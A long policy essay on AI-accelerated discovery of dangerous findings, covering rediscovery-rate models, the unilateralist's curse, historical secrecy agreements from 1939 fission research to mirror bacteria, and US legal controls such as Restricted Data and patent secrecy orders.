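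Defenders often can't patch the vulnerability that a biological finding reveals. If researchers publish a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need a new vaccine, and for some viruses nobody knows how to make one. HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, nearly four decades after scientists identified the virus. Even a successful vaccine takes far longer than a software patch to reach people, and some of them may refuse it. But defenders can act on some biological findings, so it would be a mistake, for example, to keep the finding about the cattle vaccine from its manufacturer.

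Some vulnerabilities outside biology are also hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's entire lock system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but such publications were normal in computer security. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

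Shevlane and Dafoe's list doesn't weight its factors, so two people could apply it to the same paper and disagree. It also considers only security, and a finding that slightly helps attackers might still be worth publishing for its medical or scientific benefits.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that somebody withholds a finding while defenders work on a repair that takes M years. Let λ (lambda) be the rate of rediscovery, so that in any short period dt the chance that someone else makes the discovery is λ·dt. If the rate never changes, the chance that the secret survives all M years is e^(−λM). The chance of losing it before defenders finish the repair is therefore

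P = 1 − e^(−λM)

The best-known estimate of λ comes from software flaws in the years before AI could find them. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published in 2017 by the American research institute RAND, studied 207 exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016, and the flaws behind them. It reports that in a typical year other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. For percentages this small, the yearly chance and the rate are almost the same, so λ is about 0.057 per year.

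Replacing an encryption method that is built into many devices might take five years. Then λM is 0.285 and P is 25%. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast. λM becomes 2.85 and P rises to 94%. Shorter repairs are much safer:

| Length of the repair | Chance of rediscovery first, λ = 0.057 | Chance of rediscovery first, λ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5% |
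| 90 days | 1% | 13% |
| 1 year | 6% | 43% |
| 5 years | 25% | 94% |

Because P depends only on λ multiplied by M, faster repair can cancel out faster rediscovery. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the five-year repair takes six months and P is 25% again. Software shows some signs of faster repair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those flaws were simpler or the reports were clearer. But the survey found no noticeable change overall in the time from report to fix.

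Some organisations that find flaws are now pressing software makers to fix them faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time makers get before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws. At the higher rate in the table, this would reduce the chance of rediscovery from 13% to 5%, if the makers can fix flaws that fast.

Users must also install a patch before it protects them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains the view of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch very quickly. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as the patch appears. Keeping the flaw secret protects users only until the maker releases the patch, so someone who installs it a month late is vulnerable for that month.

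### How fast rediscovery really is

RAND's 5.7% figure is uncertain even for the years it covers. The same data put the average life of a secret flaw at 6.9 years. If the rate λ is constant, the average life is 1/λ, so λ would be about 0.145 and the five-year risk 52%, roughly double the earlier result. The 5.7% is the median over one-year periods, while the 6.9 years comes from a curve of how long the flaws survived.

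RAND also couldn't see what attackers knew. It could compare the flaws the group knew about only with those that became public, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy are worried about a slightly different question. A spy who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so it may never become public.

For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched the records of more than 2,600 security flaws, in programs such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, for cases where two separate parties had reported the same one. They found duplicates for 12.7% of the flaws.

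AI has almost certainly raised that share, but the new figures are rough. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that people now report "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, more than once. That is less than three times the 12.7% figure. Bagnall doesn't say how quickly the duplicates arrived, but if they all came within 90 days, λ would be about 1.6 per year, almost 30 times RAND's figure. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reports that independent groups using AI have found the same flaw while it was still supposed to be secret, so at least some duplicates come quickly. A tenfold increase is a plausible guess.

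The rate of rediscovery isn't constant either. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, presumably because people often search the same place at the same time, for example when a new technique has just come out. A finding that isn't rediscovered in its first month may therefore stay secret longer than the formula suggests. But the release of a new AI model gives thousands of people a better tool on the same day, which could cause a new burst of rediscoveries.

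Rumours can do the same. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, early enough to exploit it well before the public patch. A warning that leaves out the details may still raise λ for the finding it is meant to protect.

However, most rediscovered flaws never hurt anyone. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) describes a count of 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI's help. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is probably higher, but most flaws evidently aren't worth an attacker's trouble. Secrecy matters for the few that are, and discoverers can't always tell which those will be.

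### Open-weight models and lead time

The lag between open-weight and closed models is one rough guide to how long it will take others to reproduce a dangerous discovery made by an AI model. For cyber capabilities, the lag mentioned earlier is four to seven months, so in about half a year anyone with a downloaded model may be able to find a flaw that a company's best public model can find today.

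Six months is enough time to patch a browser but far too little to replace an encryption method. Suppose λ stays at 0.057 per year for six months and then jumps to 0.57. A 60-day repair then carries a risk of about 1%. A five-year repair carries a risk of 93%, only slightly lower than the 94% if the higher rate had applied from the start.

The lag is a poor guide to when weaker models can reproduce a particular finding, partly because it describes general performance on tests. A weaker model may succeed sooner than the lag suggests if someone runs it enough times. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models behind the frontier could rediscover real flaws that AI had found. They found most of the flaws across many runs, but no single run did. Repeated runs helped, as did dividing the runs among different models, which missed different flaws. The test was easier than a real search because it supplied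 the files that contained the flaw, while an attacker facing a large program first has to work out where to look.

The lag also does not apply to anyone who already has a strong closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and a government with a comparable model could have done the same. Withholding a finding may give no lead time over such rivals, and a leak can end any lead time at any moment.

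Other factors make the lead time longer than the lag. Companies often make discoveries with models they haven't released, so open models have further to catch up. Rediscovery also requires someone to ask the right question and pay for the search. The lag could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lead time, and nobody knows by how much. It is still useful for planning. If a repair will take much longer than half a year, defenders shouldn't count on secrecy to protect them until they finish it.

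### The unilateralist's curse

A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, n people or organisations hold the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each holder estimates the value of publication, with some error in either direction, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic holder, whose estimate is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group.

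If each holder publishes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who holds a finding independently has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 41% with five holders and 99.5% with fifty. AI makes this worse because every rediscovery adds another holder, who may not know how many others have already decided to withhold it.

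A researcher deciding whether to publish a harmful finding may reason that it will come out soon anyway, so publishing it now does little extra harm. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise, every researcher could justify publishing on the grounds that someone else soon would.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes holders judge independently. In practice they read the same papers and consult the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all fifty always reached the same judgement, the chance of publication would be only 10%. If they worked in five laboratories and each laboratory decided as a unit, it would be 41%. Shared judgement makes it less likely that one holder publishes when the others would not, but it also means that if one holder is wrong, all of them are. The model also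 leaves out self-interest. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to publish before a rival does, which would raise p.

The curse works in reverse when a release needs everyone's consent, because one mistaken objection can block it. Suppose that a public warning would do more good than harm, but five companies must approve it and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks the warning is then 41%, and with fifty companies it is 99.5%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If any worried party could stop publication, the likely problem would therefore be too little disclosure instead of too much.

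A majority vote avoids both problems, at least in the model. If five holders each wrongly favour publication with probability 0.1, a majority of them will do so less than 1% of the time. But people who have made the same discovery separately often don't know about each other, so they can't hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each of them imagine how the vote would go and act on the result. Alternatively, each can require a larger expected benefit before publishing, the more holders there are likely to be. In one version of their model, a lone holder should publish if the estimated value is above zero, but one of four holders should publish only if the estimate exceeds the typical size of an estimation error.

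*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, because holders who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational holders but doubt that real people can do the calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, defending unilateral action in general. History gives this view some support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. The case also fits their model poorly, because secrecy about the war protected the government that employed those colleagues. The curse is a better argument for caution about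 the details of a virus, because the people who want those kept secret usually have less to hide.

### Findings assembled from public pieces

A secret can come out even if none of its holders publishes it. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and printed it.

AI agents that can read most of a field's literature make this sort of work much easier. The group in the cattle vaccine example started from published genetic data, so anybody with a similar agent could repeat the analysis. Withholding the conclusion would help only until somebody else asked the same question. Withholding one of the pieces would work better, but only if that piece were essential and nobody else had published a substitute.

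Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much dual-use material is already public on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for policy terms and the names of laboratory techniques and dangerous agents, and found 2,361 matching papers. They then had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 score each of the 1,000 most recent matches three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might help a virus infect new species. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

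The 23% comes from a sample of papers that had already matched a search for dangerous terms, not from all biology papers. If the other matching papers were similar, the method would flag about 550 of the original 52,713, or 1%.

Even the 1% depends heavily on the model. An open-weight model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's scores also varied from one run to the next, and they weren't consistent enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the results on a large scale. They may also have missed a lot, because the most useful details tend to be in a paper's methods, supplementary files or code, and because a keyword search overlooks papers that use different words.

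Sharma and colleagues say they looked only for technical detail in the papers, and did not test whether an AI model could adapt it for a beginner or whether the beginner could then use it. They also scored each paper separately, so they would have missed a set of papers that seemed harmless individually but revealed something dangerous in combination. Their decision to release the scored dataset also creates a small attention hazard, because a malicious reader could use it as a shortlist.

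Better evidence about assembly comes from the research agents mentioned earlier, which independently reached findings that scientists had made but not published. There is no obvious reason why leaving a dangerous finding unpublished would better prevent its rediscovery if agents could reach it from public papers.

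## Secrecy agreed among researchers

A voluntary secrecy norm is an agreement among researchers not to publish certain findings, even though no law requires this. The research continues, and the participants may share results with each other. In a moratorium, by contrast, researchers agree not to do the experiments at all.

The best-known moratorium, in genetics, began in July 1974, when eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, with journalists in the room, that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Secrecy would have been pointless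 because the danger was an accident, and every laboratory needed to know about it. A secrecy norm is better suited to cases where researchers trust their own laboratories but fear what others would do with the results.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anybody knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they also suspected Szilard of wanting to make money because he had taken out a patent, which he hoped would let him control how people used his ideas.

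News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939 and made the danger much more real. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases more than one new neutron, those can split more nuclei. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

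On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In *Reminiscences*, his later account printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes the letter as a request for physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and not publish. The letter itself was more tentative, and in it Szilard promised to send a telegram if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, without mentioning secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, so the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

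The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. The crucial number of neutrons released by each fission was still unpublished. At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, sent a telegram to Paris with detailed terms. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

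The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was cooperating. Niels Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. But Joliot refused, and about a week after the telegram his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group then abandoned the plan and published its own results.

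Joliot's team had several reasons, most of them sensible. They believed in open science, and they expected a nuclear power station long before a bomb. If others published first, they might lose both the credit and the money for further work. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. An American news agency had also already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were a harmless side effect, but to the team in Paris it looked as if the secret was out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth gives a slightly different reason: a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

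Expecting somebody else to publish is therefore enough to make a researcher hold out against secrecy, even one who isn't reckless and doesn't want anybody to build a bomb. Szilard thought that if the Americans kept quiet anyway, Joliot would have to join them, because they would see his results while he couldn't see theirs. That argument assumes that scientists mind missing their rivals' results more than losing credit for their own, which seems doubtful for most of them.

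The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart credits the paper with prompting official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This partly supports Szilard, but fission itself was already public. Since two teams had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, a third would probably have counted them soon.

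### The American review committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing, and their government didn't want to get involved. Szilard raised the matter with the official uranium committee, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

A few were already doing so. Szilard had held back one of his own papers in February. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough for graphite to be suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would produce a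 new fissionable element, later called plutonium.

Then, in June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, so they weren't defying anyone by publishing it. An agreement to withhold dangerous findings doesn't restrain researchers who don't realise that their finding is dangerous.

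Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. (Smyth dates the proposal to April, Weart to about the beginning of June.) An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the five other members of a uranium subcommittee and told the editor their decision. This system could catch a paper like McMillan and Abelson's because it relied on editors as well as authors. Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. It was not until 1946 that a statement announced that the army wished to relax its wartime restrictions and asked for the release of withheld research (APS News, 2024).

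Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. But most physicists soon moved to war work, and the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to zero, so the arrangement was probably not seriously tested for more than a year or two.

The war better explains why the second attempt succeeded than the protection of priority, which the 1939 plan had also offered. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The committee also needed agreement in only one country, where nearly all important physics papers went through one editor's office. And Breit held a position on the National Research Council, while Szilard had no job in early 1939.

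The graphite result is the best evidence that the secrecy mattered. German scientists made the same measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and switched to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote a similar judgement from a history of American classification. However, the German project had other problems. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recalls that Werner Heisenberg asked for so little money in 1942 that the armaments minister concluded the physicists weren't serious. The secrecy also hurt the British, whose reactor scientists dismissed carbon too.

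### Silence as a signal

Outsiders may notice if a busy field suddenly stops publishing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he kept looking for uranium research while serving as an air force lieutenant, and saw that foreign journals had stopped publishing their regular articles on the subject. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were building a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

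It's unclear how much the letter achieved. The same museum's biography, *Georgy Flerov*, notes that Stalin may never have seen it. In October 1941, Soviet spies had obtained a British report on whether a bomb was feasible, although Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. By the time Stalin ordered a small uranium project in September 1942, he had also received intelligence about German work. Silence alone therefore didn't start the Soviet project, but at least one physicist correctly inferred a secret from it. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin's later recollection that the lack of any American response to Flerov's own discovery helped convince the Soviets.

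How much silence reveals depends on how many innocent explanations it has. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project. If it does, there is a 90% chance that its papers will disappear. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that they will disappear for some other reason. Once they have disappeared, the probability of a secret project is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

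If papers disappear for innocent reasons half the time, the same calculation gives only 31%. These numbers are invented, but the war was a possible innocent reason for papers to disappear. Soviet nuclear physics had itself stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books. Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight.

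A group that wants to avoid sending this signal has to keep publishing some results. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the change. Withholding two results out of a hundred leaves a much smaller gap than withholding all of them. Such gaps are also easier to look for now. Flerov noticed one in spare moments at the front, whereas an AI agent could follow every active group in a field and report when one stops publishing.

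### Later agreements in cryptography and biology

Later agreements varied a great deal in how many people had to consent and in how much they withheld:

| Case | Who had to agree | What they withheld | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | The number of neutrons per fission | Joliot refused, and everyone published |
| Fission, 1940 | American authors and editors | Sensitive fission papers | The agreement held through the war |
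| Cryptography, from 1980 | Individual authors, at the NSA's request | Whatever the NSA asked them to change | The NSA asked for few changes |
| Journals, 2003 | Editors of more than 20 journals | Papers that an editor judged too dangerous | Editors decided case by case |
| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Two teams and two journals | Methods and mutations | Both papers appeared in full within months |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | One team and one journal | A genetic sequence | The sequence later became public |

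The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When academics began to publish serious work on encryption in the 1970s, the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and so couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed.

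Instead they proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or delays, and would explain why as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply.

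By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair number of researchers must have cooperated. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the procedure still in use, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research.

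That is a good record, but the scheme faced few hard cases. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and disliked that a journal's reviewers would read each manuscript at the same time as its own reviewers did. When an author or reader objected, the agency had little power. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites a 1989 *New York Times* report of a paper on codes that was released despite the NSA's objections.

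George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He had reason to be wary, since the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify it. The review was still voluntary in 1996, so his fear of compulsory review looks exaggerated. His objection about basic research is harder to answer, because an attack on one code often starts as general mathematics.

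In biology, journals were the first to organise. Editors began to work together after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and in 2003 the Journal Editors and Authors Group stated that a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit "should be modified, or not be published". Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw this as a pre-emptive move to avert heavy-handed government regulation. The cryptographers' scheme had a similar background, so the threat of a law probably contributed to both norms.

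The statement also committed journals to printing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, which is often the detail an editor would want to remove. Computational research makes this conflict worse. Most journals now require researchers to release their models or code, as Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). Journals make exceptions for biosecurity case by case.

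The bird flu papers tested this system in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a board of experts advising the American government recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations. The journals were willing if researchers with a legitimate need could still get the details, but nobody set up a way to share them in time. In February 2012 participants at a WHO meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

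Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause the experiments themselves. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year, longer than the secrecy lasted. One likely reason is that it was too late to keep much of the existing work secret. Fouchier had already described it at a conference, and reviewers and board members had read the papers. Nobody had yet done the next round of experiments, so there were no results to leak.

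The botulinum case was simpler because it involved only one team and one journal, so no other group could refuse to cooperate. In 2013 researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, found in a sick infant. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known to work against it, and they planned to release the sequence once one existed. Further tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and by 2015 the sequence was public. While it was secret, most other laboratories couldn't check the mistaken claim that justified withholding it.

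### Chemistry, protein design and mirror bacteria

The first case involving AI came in 2022, when scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described an exercise they had prepared for a conference on new security threats. They had altered a drug-design model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents. The team published an account of the exercise but withheld the molecules and some details of the method.

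In the terms introduced earlier, they withheld the data and deliberately released the idea. This was reasonable if the aim was to warn other companies, which couldn't guard against a danger they hadn't heard of. But the idea was most of what a skilled chemist with similar software would need to repeat the exercise. The scientists themselves conceded that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. (Making such a substance is much harder than having a computer propose it, so this is far from a recipe for a weapon.)

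In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of shared commitments, and many others signed later. They promised to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm, to report worrying practices, and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. An outsider could in principle check the promise about DNA orders, but each signatory decides what counts as harmful research. The commitments provide for no inspector or penalty, and there seems to be no systematic public record of whether people have kept them. Safeguards are generally scarce in biological AI tools, which isn't encouraging but is weak evidence about whether these signatories have kept their promises.

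Designers could also release a model while withholding some of the data behind it, as Lynda Stuart suggested at the National Academies workshop. But she said the model would be less useful for work such as developing treatments, and a determined person could retrain it on other data.

By contrast, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. Nobody can build one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells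 themselves. The group asked researchers not to create such organisms and funders not to pay for attempts.

The public warning about mirror bacteria is closer to Asilomar than to Szilard's secrecy. Publicity made sense because building a mirror bacterium would take years of expensive work, so an early warning gave attackers little they could use immediately. People who might have built one by accident or with good intentions also needed to know why they should stop. If the scientists had kept quiet, others would have continued, unaware of the danger, as McMillan and Abelson did. But the warning also draws attention to the idea, and the case for publicity weakens if AI shortens the work from a decade to three or four years.

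### Conditions for an agreement to hold

The successes and failures suggest that an agreement among researchers to keep work secret holds when only a few groups can do the work, they see the threat in much the same way, they can tell when someone breaks the agreement, and they trust a competent reviewer to decide doubtful cases.

AI most weakens the condition that only a few people can make the discovery. In early 1939 only the teams in Paris and New York were looking for neutrons from fission in this way, because the experiment took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. Even then, one refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy. Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. Now thousands of organisations could afford a search like the one that found the HAWK attack, and the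 person running it needn't be an expert in that kind of cryptography. With so many organisations able to make such a discovery, the unilateralist's curse described earlier becomes severe. The problem is smaller where findings need expensive laboratory tests.

The one exception is a finding that needs the very best models, because only a handful of companies can make it for the first few months. These companies know who their rivals are and can telephone each other, so they are better placed than Szilard and Joliot were to agree on secrecy. Their agreement to keep the finding secret lasts only until open-weight models catch up or a laboratory in another country makes the finding first. (A later section discusses whether these companies should also withhold their methods of building AI.)

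Breaches are also becoming harder to detect. When Joliot published in *Nature*, everyone knew at once that the plan had failed. Academics who break a secrecy norm usually publish openly because they want credit, but a criminal gang or an intelligence agency that finds the same flaw wants to keep it secret. As AI enables more people who never intended to publish to make discoveries, the absence of a publication becomes weaker evidence that a secret is safe. Researchers who agreed to withhold a weakness could do so for years while attackers use it, leaving only the victims uninformed.

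A shared view of the threat depends more on events than on technology. Many American physicists came to agree on the threat only after France fell. AI may still make agreement harder, since the people it brings into a field haven't trained together and may not know its customs. But an AI model that checks manuscripts could also flag sensitive results for researchers in McMillan and Abelson's position. The inconsistent scores from the bioRxiv study suggest that a person would need to check these warnings.

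That check requires reviewers, whose time is limited. The NSA had the right expertise and few papers to review, though its interest in breaking codes gave authors a reason to distrust its advice. Even in 1982, Wallerstein doubted that other fields could match those conditions. Independent experts can reduce the distrust, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group tried to do in 2026, but the workload is growing, and checking a single result can take weeks, as it did with the AES attack. More staff and better software could ease the shortage of reviewers, but spending more won't reduce the number of people who own a capable model.

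## Secrecy and review imposed by governments

Joliot could reject Szilard's plan because no law stopped him from publishing. A government can threaten researchers who publish with prison, but only within its borders and only if a law covers the finding. The United States has no general law that makes private research secret, only several narrower ones, and most discoveries by AI systems fall outside all of them.

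### Nuclear information that is born secret

The strictest of these controls is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified.

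Restricted Data is classified automatically, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the restriction applies even if someone works the information out alone, without access to government documents. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that anyone who communicates it with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face fines and prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law.

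The Department of Energy's rules are less sweeping. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. The department then has to notify the public, but the notice need not reveal any details, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints the regulations. A private physicist could therefore hold information that is secret by statute but that neither official knows about.

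Restricted Data stays classified after a leak, although the Department of Energy may consider declassifying it if the leak is credible. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data. This rule avoids an attention hazard, since a weapons scientist who corrected one amateur bomb design would show everybody which design to read. It also makes it harder for an innocent author to find out whether their work contains classified information.

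### Patent secrecy orders

A patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and patent offices publish what they grant. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government prevent publication. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how patent office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency or another interested department. If the head of that agency considers publication harmful to national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025).

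The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, must then keep it secret or risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The current list of subjects is secret. The government has released the 1971 version, which includes chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, though a congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real".

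At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders on inventions were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government had imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356, and the NSA sponsored two. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, so the growth has slowed. The great majority of orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to a private inventor, but 18 in 2025 did.

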